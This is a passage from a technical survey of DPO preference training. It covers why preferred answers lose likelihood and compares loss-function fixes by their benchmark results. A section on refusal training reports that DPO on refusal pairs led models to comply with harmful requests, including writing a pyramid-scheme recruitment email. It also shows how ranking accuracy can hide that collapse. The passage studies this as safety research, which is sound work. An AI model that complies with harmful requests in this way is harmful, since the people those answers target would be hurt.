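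Another version, based on total variation distance, is also sensitive to the level but gives much less protection. It raises $\sigma(r)$ for winners, but $\sigma$ is nearly flat when $r$ is far below zero, so the loss would barely push up a preferred response that has already fallen a long way. A loss can therefore break translation invariance and still fail to reverse a preferred response's fall.

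Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on lists of five responses. Both the reverse-KL and total-variation versions beat Plackett–Luce DPO in ranking accuracy and answer quality. The ranking measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't show whether the preferred responses kept their probability. Only the reverse-KL version should protect that probability, so tracking it in both versions would directly test whether the protection improves the answers.

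## Do changes to the loss keep preferred answers likely, and at what cost?

Most proposed fixes keep DPO's comparison of two answers and change how strongly training affects each answer's likelihood. Several stop preferred answers from becoming less likely, but there is much less evidence that this also makes models better. Some fixes keep the likelihood up by letting the model learn very little.

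### How hard to push on each answer

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* writes all these losses in a common form. If $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, each training step moves the parameters along

$$d_+\, g_+ - d_-\, g_-$$

The model and the data determine the gradients, so the loss only chooses the two numbers $d_+$ and $d_-$. In DPO they are always equal. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients. When $\rho$ is positive, a small step leaves the preferred answer no less likely and the dispreferred one no more likely if

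$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_+}{d_-} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|}$$

The paper calls this interval the disentanglement band. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, with squared lengths of 4 and 16 and an inner product of 6, the band runs from 1.5 to 2.67. The table shows the effects of a small step, in units of $C$, at different settings.

| $d_+$ and $d_-$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap |
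|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (DPO) | −2 | −10 | +8 |
| 1.5 and 1 | 0 | −7 | +7 |
| 1 and 0.67 | 0 | −4.7 | +4.7 |
| 3 and 1 | +6 | +2 | +4 |

A loss can make the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely by pushing the preferred answer up harder or pushing the dispreferred one down less. If either change goes too far, both answers become more likely.

### Supporting the preferred answer

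The simplest fix adds an SFT term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The SFT term adds $\lambda$ to $d_+$ and leaves $d_-$ unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO starts with a push of 0.05 on each answer, so a $\lambda$ of 0.025 raises $d_+/d_-$ to 1.5, just enough to stop the fall in the example. DPO's pushes shrink as the margin grows, but the SFT term stays constant. At a margin of 3, DPO's pushes are about 0.005 and the ratio is about 6, so both answers gain probability.

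*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports the most encouraging result. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got 73.1% of answers right after one round of training with the SFT term, compared with 60.3% after plain DPO on the same pairs. Both runs started from SFT on the preferred answers, so the earlier SFT stage can't explain the gap.

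*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding an SFT term to the loss kept preferred responses more likely, but the agents solved fewer problems. Late in the third round of training, the log-probability of the preferred responses was −126 with the term and −166 without it. The dispreferred responses were also more likely with the term, at −222 against −350, which reduced the gap between the two from 184 to 96.

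DPO-Positive, from the *Smaug* paper by Pal and colleagues, acts only when it is needed. As *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, they designed it for pairs of answers that differ by only a few edits. Writing $r_+$ and $r_-$ for the implicit rewards of the two answers, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_+ - r_- - \lambda \max(0, -r_+)\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the preferred answer is at least as likely as under the reference model, and grows in proportion to any drop below that level. Pal and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 5 to 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024).

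The table compares three ways training could reach a margin of 3 on one pair, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$. It lists the push on each answer's implicit reward, with the preferred answer first.

| $r_+$ and $r_-$ | DPO loss | DPO pushes | DPO-Positive loss | DPO-Positive pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −2.5 | 0.049 | +0.05, −0.05 | 0.049 | +0.05, −0.05 |
| −0.1 and −3.1 | 0.049 | +0.05, −0.05 | 0.079 | +0.46, −0.08 |
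| −1 and −4 | 0.049 | +0.05, −0.05 | 2.127 | +5.28, −0.88 |

In the last row, the preferred answer's log-probability has dropped by 10. DPO's loss is already low, so DPO has almost stopped training on the pair. DPO-Positive heavily penalizes the drop, so it pushes the preferred answer up about a hundred times as hard as DPO does.

Under DPO-Positive, the ratio of the two pushes is $1+\lambda$ when the preferred answer has fallen below its starting probability, and 1 otherwise. In the entanglement example, a ratio of 6 raises both answers and a ratio of 1 lowers both. If the gradients stay fixed and the steps are small, training therefore alternates between the two ratios, and the preferred answer stays at its starting probability. The average ratio is 1.5, the bottom of the band, and the dispreferred answer falls at a rate of $7C$ instead of $10C$. DPO-Positive finds the right balance for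 each pair automatically, but it only keeps the preferred answer from falling below its starting probability and doesn't raise it further.

*Rethinking DPO* objects that the penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred answer's probability approaches zero. This limitation hardly matters for long answers, because their probabilities are practically zero from the start. In the example, a drop of 10 in log-probability raises the loss from 0.05 to 2.13.

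### Setting a target for each score

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, borrow the approach that worked in search ranking and combine the comparison with a loss on each score. If $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the log ratios of the two answers, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\ell_+ - \ell_-) + \Big(\ell_+ - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\ell_- + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the targets are +5 and −5, so the preferred answer should become 148 times more likely and the dispreferred one 148 times less likely. At the start of training, each squared term has a gradient of size 10, while the comparison's is 0.5. Near the targets, the comparison contributes almost nothing. At this setting, Cal-DPO is therefore mostly a regression loss with a small ranking loss added. Its negative target for dispreferred answers avoids the problem squared error had in the LiPO experiments, where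 even bad answers had positive targets.

As with NCA, the pushes on the two answers start out equal, so the preferred answer can still lose probability at first. In the entanglement example, its log-probability falls by about 0.2 and then rises to the target.

Cal-DPO's fixed target omits the $\log Z(x)$ term from the ideal policy's log ratio, so it assumes that every preferred answer should become more likely. In the earlier example, it would make the fair answer more likely, even though that answer should have lost probability to the excellent ones.

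Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. With DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred answers fell below zero, while with Cal-DPO it stayed positive and kept rising. The implicit reward of the dispreferred answers fell with both methods. Xiao and colleagues also report that Cal-DPO scored better than DPO on reasoning benchmarks. A rival group has since confirmed the effect on likelihood, as described below, but not the benchmark gains.

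### Bringing back the answers outside the pair

Guo and colleagues showed that DPO would determine each answer's probability if its penalty covered every possible response. Their practical method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), treats all the unlabelled responses as a single item, which they call a hyper response. Its probability is easy to compute as one minus the total probability of the labelled responses.

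For pairs, one version of the method is DPO with some invented labels:

$$-\frac{1}{\eta^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \bar\mu}\Big[\bar p(y_1 \succ y_2)\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y_1) - r_\theta(y_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\bar\mu$ gives the labelled responses a total weight of $\eta$ and the hyper response the rest. $\bar p$ is the recorded preference between two labelled responses, and any comparison with the hyper response counts as a tie.

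In the earlier three-outcome example, "everything else" serves as the hyper response. With $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the loss has a single optimum, with probabilities of about 0.69 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.16 for everything else. The preferred answer, A, becomes more likely, since it started at 0.50. Policy 2, which almost never produced A, is no longer a solution.

For long answers, the hyper response has a probability of almost 1 both before and after training, so its implicit reward is close to zero. The ties then pull the implicit reward of each labelled answer towards zero, while the recorded preference pushes the two rewards apart. With $\eta = 0.5$, they settle at about +0.53 and −0.53. When $\beta$ is 0.1, these correspond to log ratios of about +5.3 and −5.3, which are very close to Cal-DPO's targets even though the two methods start from different theories.

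The hyper response can't control how probability moves among the unlabelled answers. Guo and colleagues accept this, but argue that it does little harm because most unlabelled answers start out extremely unlikely and their total probability is fixed. For long answers, though, that total is always close to 1, so fixing it constrains little, and probability could still shift from good unlabelled answers to bad ones.

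In the reported experiments, PRO raised the probability of preferred responses. On Pythia-6.9B trained with HH-RLHF, it also kept answer length and quality steady, while plain DPO produced much longer answers and its win rate fell. All the methods in that test used $\beta = 0.1$, which may not suit DPO.

Fixing the level of the answers' likelihoods did not prevent every failure. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the preferred answers and trained on individual good and bad labels, a model trained with a version of PRO won only 5.57% of comparisons and repeated meaningless tokens. Raising the weight on the penalty from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the win rate with all the data.

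Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, keep the total probability of the pair steady instead. Their method, N-DPO, scores answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, written $\bar\pi$, and adds this penalty:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^2$$

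Suppose these averages start at 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the dispreferred one. If the dispreferred average falls to 0.3, the preferred one must rise to 0.6 for the penalty to be zero. If both fall, the penalty pushes both back up.

Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and found that the likelihood of preferred answers fell under DPO but stayed roughly the same throughout N-DPO. Under DPO, most tokens changed in log-probability by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the worst token in an answer typically dropped by around 10. A few such drops can make a whole answer far less likely while the model's other predictions barely change, which helps explain how DPO can improve a chatbot while making preferred answers less likely. N-DPO mainly reduced the size of those few large drops.

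Pipano and colleagues trace the problem back to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which average some function $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses, where $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Replacing KL with another member of the family gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_+) - \beta f'(t_-)\big)$$

For KL, $f(t) = t\log t$, which is smallest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the labelled responses. That penalty is smallest when each labelled response has lost 63% of its probability. If some unlabelled response has a reward at least as high, every optimum of this objective lowers each labelled response's probability by at least 63%. To avoid this, $f$ must have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above.

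The SquaredPO loss uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1. It amounts to DPO with $\beta$ divided by $t$, so the effective $\beta$ grows as an answer becomes less likely. The condition on $f$ is necessary but not sufficient, and in the SquaredPO experiments the preferred answers still lost probability, though less than under DPO.

Pipano and colleagues attribute the stability of the preferred answer's probability to the growing $\beta$. But $\beta$ also grows for the dispreferred answer, usually by more, so the margin quickly becomes large and training on the pair stops. This early stop may be what protects the preferred answer. With $\beta = 0.01$ and the preferred answer unchanged, the dispreferred log-probability must fall by 500 to reach a margin of 5 under DPO, but by only about 4.7 under SquaredPO.

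The results fit that interpretation. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs and compared its summaries with the model's summaries from before this training.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from overtraining, but its summaries never became noticeably better than the starting model's. Stopping DPO after one epoch would have worked just as well. After one epoch, the two methods also nearly tied on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% and 29.6%, adjusted for length) and on MT-bench. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so tuning might improve its results.

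### Weakening the downward push

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the dispreferred answer's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_+ - f\, r_-\big)$$

The ratio of the pushes becomes $1/f$. In the entanglement example, $f = 0.67$ stops the preferred answer from becoming less likely, but the gap grows by only $4.7C$ per step instead of $8C$.

The paper proves that this trade-off holds more generally for a single step. Compared with a DPO step, the preferred log-probability changes by $(1-f)$ times a quantity with the same sign as $g_+ \cdot g_-$. A smoothed version of the share of correctly ordered pairs changes by $(1-f)$ times a quantity with the same sign as $g_+ \cdot g_- - \|g_-\|^2$. So when the two gradients point in similar directions, weakening the downward push helps the preferred answer, but it hurts the ordering unless the dispreferred gradient is short compared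 with the preferred one.

On UltraFeedback test pairs, with Llama 3-8B after SFT, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. So for most of the remaining 28.6%, a weaker downward push makes the preferred answer less likely than it would be under DPO.

In the example, the update with $f = 0.67$ widens the gap less than the DPO update does, partly because it moves the parameters only about 62% as far. Per unit of distance moved, the gap grows only about 6% more slowly, so a higher learning rate could make up much of the difference.

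The researchers recommend values of $f$ close to 1, which reduce the margin only slightly but also do little to protect the preferred answer. With $f = 0.95$, the preferred answer in the example still falls by $1.7C$ instead of $2C$. In their experiments with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, DPO-Shift raised the probability of preferred answers compared with DPO, and models trained with it beat DPO-trained models on MT-bench and in a win-rate test.

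*Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push only for dispreferred answers that are already unlikely, which are the ones that should cause squeezing. If $s$ is the geometric mean of the dispreferred answer's token probabilities, the default loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_+ - g\, r_-\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

The gate $g$ is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.2, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.1, and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05. Training treats $g$ as a constant at each step. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead of their mean.

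The gate weakens the downward push on the rejected answer, but it can also greatly strengthen the upward push on the preferred one. Suppose $r_+ = 0$, $r_- = -3$ and $s = 0.05$. DPO pushes each answer with a strength of 0.047. With the gate, the margin in the loss is only 0.23, so the upward push is 0.44 and the downward push is 0.034. The downward push falls by less than a third, while the upward push becomes about nine times as strong. Much of the protection must therefore come from continuing to push the preferred answer up, as an SFT term does.

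The paper compares the gate with several alternatives on Pythia-410M, trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The table shows the change in log-probability since SFT and the growth in the gap between the two answers. "Extend" is Ren and Sutherland's procedure of running SFT on both answers first.

| Method | Preferred | Gap | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| "Extend", then DPO | −12.20 | 8.86 | −20.27 |
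| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | 14.81 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | 8.48 | −1.42 |

The methods that stopped or nearly stopped the fall in preferred answers' likelihood, including Cal-DPO, which uses no gate, had a gap between preferred and rejected answers around 40% smaller than DPO's. DPO-Shift hardly reduced the fall, and its gap was slightly larger than DPO's, although the theory predicts a smaller one. The theory covers only a single step. Over a full run, a smaller $f$ also keeps the loss from levelling off, so training continues for longer.

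The gate made preferred answers more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The size of the problem under plain DPO varied a great deal. For LLaMA-7B, the preferred answers' log-probability fell by only 0.06 on HH-RLHF and rose by 1.13 on UltraFeedback.

The evidence on answer quality is far weaker. In 32 comparisons, judges preferred the gated models 52.0% to 68.7% of the time, but every comparison used the same 30 prompts. With so few prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The paper includes no standard chat benchmarks and acknowledges that they are needed.

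Reward calibration, from *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, aims for the middle of the band. At each step it measures the lengths of the two gradients and rescales the update to

$$\sqrt{\frac{q^*}{q}}\; d_+\, g_+ \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{q}{q^*}}\; d_-\, g_-, \qquad q = \frac{d_+}{d_-}, \quad q^* = \frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|}$$

For DPO, this gives the same direction as dividing each gradient by its length, as Yuan and colleagues proposed. To save time, the method estimates the lengths from the output layer and smooths them over recent steps. On models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B, training more often kept the likelihood of the preferred answer steady while that of the dispreferred answer fell.

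The headline result is a rise in Mistral-7B's average benchmark score from 24.3 with plain DPO to 36.4 with calibration, but the baseline looks faulty. Plain DPO scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gets about 25%, yet it scored 37.6% on GSM8K, almost the same as the models with normal averages. DDRO, another method tested without calibration, had exactly the same scores as DPO on ARC and two other benchmarks. Two different training methods are unlikely to damage a model identically, so a fault in training or testing seems more plausible than displacement. The other five methods all averaged about 36 without calibration.

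On Qwen2.5-7B, where the DPO baseline looks sound, calibration raised the average score from 44.8 to 45.3, which is within the noise. The best evidence that calibration improves answers comes from Pythia-2.8B, where the calibrated DPO model won on 70.6% of AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, apply a similar idea to models that describe images. They argue that displacement makes these models lose confidence in what the picture shows and fall back on familiar phrases, which leads them to describe things that aren't there. Their loss has the same form as DPO-Shift, but it recomputes the multiplier as training goes on:

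$$\hat\alpha = \frac{r_+ - \delta\,(|y^+| + |y^-|)}{r_-}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1}$$

The target margin is $\delta$ times the combined length of the two answers. For answers with 200 tokens in total and $\delta = 0.1$, the target is 20. When $r_+ = 10$ and $r_- = -20$, the margin is 30, so the multiplier drops to 0.5. If the preferred answer had instead fallen to $r_+ = -5$, with $r_-$ unchanged, the margin would be 15 and the multiplier would be at its maximum of 1. The method lowers the multiplier once the margin is large enough, whether or not the preferred answer has become less likely.

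Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 320,000 private pairs. The preferred answers' implicit reward ended near +10, compared with +2 under DPO, and the margin was slightly larger. A reward of +2 is still positive, so the preferred answers were more likely after DPO than at the start, although their likelihood had fallen from a higher point earlier in training.

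On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO, 89.2 after ACPO and 89.0 after DPO-Shift with $f$ set to 0.95. On a test of following instructions about images, it scored 0.48 before training, 0.50 after DPO and 0.57 after ACPO. These are useful gains over DPO, but nobody else can repeat the experiment without the data.

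### Chat quality and general ability

Im and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of answer quality, training three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 as a measure of chat quality, and the change in average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning as a measure of how general ability changed.

| Method | Chat, Mistral-7B | Chat, Llama-3.1-8B | Chat, OLMo-7B | Tests, Mistral-7B | Tests, Llama-3.1-8B | Tests, OLMo-7B |
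|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 | | | |
| DPO | 23.66 | 21.72 | 8.96 | −2.80 | −3.25 | −1.58 |
| DPO plus SFT term | 20.11 | 4.12 | 2.69 | +3.88 | +0.53 | −4.89 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.22 | 15.92 | 4.42 | +0.81 | +1.38 | +1.28 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | 24.97 | 9.88 | −0.98 | +3.04 | +0.72 |

DPO made all three models better at chat and worse on the tests. DPO-Positive did roughly the reverse, though two of its models were almost exactly as good at chat as before training. N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for every model. Im and colleagues describe the chat gain for Llama as more than 20%, but the figures in their table work out to 15%.

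The weak results for the SFT term and DPO-Positive are little evidence of how well those methods work. Both turn into plain DPO as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so a search that included small enough values should have found a model about as good at chat as DPO's. The Llama model trained with the SFT term also failed to learn the preferences at all. It ordered only 37.7% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance, while the DPO model ordered 74.7% correctly.

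N-DPO differs from DPO in averaging over tokens as well as in adding the penalty. Im and colleagues tested the averaging alone and found that adding the penalty improved chat quality further. The penalty was less successful with SimPO, where it slightly lowered Llama's chat score, from 26.7 to 25.5, and lowered OLMo's average on the tests by about 4.1 points.

Guo and colleagues made the fairest comparison with DPO because they tried the same range of $\beta$ for every method and reported each method's best results. They trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

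| Benchmark | DPO | NCA | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 18.36 | 17.21 | 20.21 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 19.80 | 13.43 | 19.56 |
| MT-bench | 5.52 | 6.03 | 6.06 |
| ARC | 61.77 | 58.62 | 61.26 |
| IFEval | 19.22 | 26.43 | 29.02 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.45 | 42.35 | 43.81 |
| GPQA | 32.04 | 32.14 | 32.59 |

PRO and DPO were close on four of the seven measures. PRO's clearest advantage was on IFEval, where NCA also did much better than DPO. PRO and NCA both keep the preferred answer likely, so doing this may help most when an answer has to meet exact requirements. The benefit is less clear on open-ended chat, where NCA did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but better on MT-bench.

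None of these studies tests Cal-DPO, gating, N-DPO and PRO on the same model with equal tuning. The best measurements of likelihood come from a 410-million-parameter model whose answers were barely tested, while the studies that test answers best show likelihood only as curves. An easy way to connect likelihood with answer quality would be to sweep $\lambda$ in DPO-Positive from near zero upwards and measure how chat and test scores change as the penalty for drops in the preferred answer's likelihood grows.

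## What the failure means for behaviour on new prompts

Chat and maths benchmarks don't test refusals, where making preferred answers less likely could do the most damage. When training makes one refusal less likely, the probability might go to a differently worded refusal, or to the harmful answer that the training was supposed to prevent. Razin and colleagues tested this on models trained only to refuse, and the models began complying with many more harmful requests.

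### Training a model to refuse

The experiment used Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals. Razin and colleagues kept 435 of its 450 basic prompts, using about 370 for training and 65 for testing.

Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals beat non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. The data were therefore on-policy, and nothing in them rewarded the model for being helpful. One epoch of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ had these effects on the training prompts:

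| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Log-probability of preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

The last column gives the average change over three runs. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. In the preferred response, Llama refused to write an email encouraging women to join one, and in the dispreferred response, it refused to help with a pyramid scheme. It offered other help in both. After training, the model wrote the email. This resembles the one-token experiment in which training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" briefly made "Yes" more likely.

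Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the drop in refusal rates. Training with IPO instead of DPO also lowered them. Razin and colleagues trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusals became rarer in both cases. The result for two non-refusals is less surprising, because those pairs train the model to prefer one harmful answer over another.

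The size of the drop probably depends a lot on the training settings. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the largest one that still reduced the loss over an epoch. This rule is reasonable for someone who watches only the loss, but it favours large changes to the model. In Luo and colleagues' refusal experiment with the same Gemma model, plain DPO lowered the refusal rate by only 3.5 points.

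### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the drop. The first added an SFT term to the loss, with a weight chosen to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The second replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each with one refusal and one non-refusal labelled by people. The third kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, meaning those whose responses had the least similar internal representations. The scores were length-normalised, which averages the hidden embeddings over tokens instead of summing them.

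| Training | Log-probability, Gemma | Log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO plus SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the SFT term |

Filtering, shown in the last row, raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, although the preferred responses still lost most of their probability. For Gemma, their log-probability fell about three quarters as far as under plain DPO. The amount of displacement therefore can't explain why refusals collapsed in one run and increased in the other, and the result depends instead on which responses gained the probability.

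The filtered pairs suggest a reason. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores. Training on such a pair makes a harmful answer less likely, and probably other harmful answers too, because the same weights produce them all. When both responses are refusals, training lowers the probability of a refusal instead, which can make harmful answers more likely.

If that is right, discarding every pair whose two responses have the same label might work nearly as well. This filter is much simpler and needs no hidden embeddings, but it requires a clear division into good and bad responses, which most chat data lack. The gold pairs met this condition and avoided the problem. However, they also came from other models, and the run used a learning rate five times lower, so the contrast within pairs may not fully explain the result.

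### The cost of discarding 95% of the data

Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, so at the stated batch size of 32, one pass takes one update, compared with about 12 for the full set. A model that trains so little has less opportunity to go wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because refusals increased, but the comparison doesn't include a run on a random 5% of the pairs, which would have separated the benefit of choosing pairs well from the effect of training less.

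Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55, worked as well. Beyond that, refusal rates fell again. So the method needs a cut-off, and the only way to find it for a new dataset may be to train several models and count their refusals.

Discarding pairs also removes prompts. If the filter works as intended, a request that the model refuses both times never appears in the filtered data, so the model has to keep refusing it based on what it learned from other data. That may be fine for 65 test prompts from the same benchmark. It is riskier for a rare kind of request, because the filter might remove all of its few examples. In a chat dataset, the filter could also remove most pairs of decent answers that differ only slightly, and those fine distinctions are often the reason for collecting preferences. Razin and colleagues say that the filter still needs testing on general instruction following.

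Developers could avoid some of this waste by sampling more responses. If a model refuses a certain request 80% of the time, two samples include one refusal and one harmful answer 32% of the time, while eight samples include at least one of each 83% of the time. More sampling doesn't help with requests that the model always refuses, which are probably common. If Llama had refused every prompt at its average rate of 74.4%, both responses would have been refusals for only about 55% of prompts, well below the share in the data. But refusal training probably doesn't need a pair for a request that the model always refuses.

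### Ranking well and generating well

Developers often test a preference-tuned model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of pairs where the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. The refusal rate for a prompt is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over every response that refuses, and nearly all of this huge number of responses are absent from the data. Accuracy on a pair depends only on its two responses, so when both become less likely, accuracy is the same whether the lost probability goes to other refusals or to responses that don't refuse.

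In an invented example, each test pair contains a refusal, which is preferred, and a harmful answer. For simplicity, the probabilities are the same for every test prompt.

| | Before training | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the test pair | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmful answer in the test pair | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All other refusals | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| All other harmful answers | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
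| Refusal rate | 80% | 40% | 90% |

In both models, the log ratio is −0.69 for the refusal in the pair and −1.61 for the harmful answer, so both rank every test pair correctly. They also have the same DPO loss and the same log-probability for the preferred response, but Model X refuses half as often as before, while Model Y refuses more often.

Better test pairs would reveal Model X's failure. Its other harmful answers have become about four times more likely and its other refusals half as likely, so it would usually rank a new harmful answer above a new refusal. A model that ranked every possible refusal above every possible harmful answer could not refuse less often than before. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ averages 1 over the reference model's responses, so if all refusals have higher ratios than all harmful answers, refusals as a group must become more likely. High accuracy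 is misleading when the test pairs leave out the responses that gained probability. Developers can reduce this risk by adding samples from the trained model to the test pairs.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to which of two responses the model is more likely to write. Suppose training lowers the probability of a preferred response from 0.01 to 0.005 and that of a dispreferred one from 0.10 to 0.02. The pair counts as correct, but the dispreferred response is still four times as likely. Wills and colleagues make the same point about their own accuracy measure.

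### A model that recognises answers it cannot write

An experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) completely separates the ability to check an answer from the ability to produce one. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but generally hard to find. The preferred responses were valid routes and the dispreferred ones were invalid.

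On new graphs, the model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time. But when asked to write routes, the same model produced no valid ones, even for graphs it had trained on.

More generally, they also proved that a model can give every correct response an implicit reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses has grown by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If correct responses started with a total probability of $10^{-12}$, such a model would still give a correct response less than once in 40 million attempts.

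The puzzle does not show that displacement does harm, because the model presumably couldn't write valid routes before training either. Most chat models can already write refusals, but a small Portuguese-language model had a similar problem with them. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to make this one-billion-parameter model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one attempt, which used pairs from the model itself, the training measurements were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. That is a small sample, though a model with a true refusal rate of 17% would refuse at least one of the 16 about 95% of the time. The paper attributes the failure to a strong existing habit of complying and a small dataset, and warns against trusting the margin or accuracy without checking what the model writes.

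### New wordings and new subjects

Razin and colleagues (2025) tested how well the preference carries over to new responses by comparing the implicit reward with an explicit reward model. The explicit model uses the same network but computes its score by applying one extra layer to the final hidden embedding. The researchers trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked new pairs correctly.

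The implicit reward usually did worse than the explicit reward model on ordinary test pairs from UltraFeedback. It also did worse when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into another language. On maths and code, which were new subjects, it did about as well or better. So its main weakness was in recognising the same content in different words.

One theoretical explanation is that training an explicit reward model changes the scores of other responses mainly according to how similar their hidden embeddings are to those of the trained responses. With an implicit reward, the particular tokens matter much more. Making one response more likely can therefore leave the probability of a response with the same meaning but different words unchanged, or even lower it.

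A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and the theory doesn't guarantee that training on one polite refusal will make all polite refusals more likely. The experiments measured ranking, not refusal rates, so applying the theory to what models write is an inference.

Sasaki and Sato found that, on GPT-2, DPO training on one kind of preference, such as helpfulness, interfered 11 to 35 times less with another kind, such as harmlessness, than SFT did. But they measured interference through changes in the margin, which would look healthy in both models in the invented example. Their result therefore can't rule out a change in how often the model refuses.

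The study of negative learning, which found that DPO's downward push mattered more later in training on unfamiliar prompts, examined the model's own answers. It is therefore more relevant to the question, but it covered requests for help and not refusals.

### Which properties of the data matter

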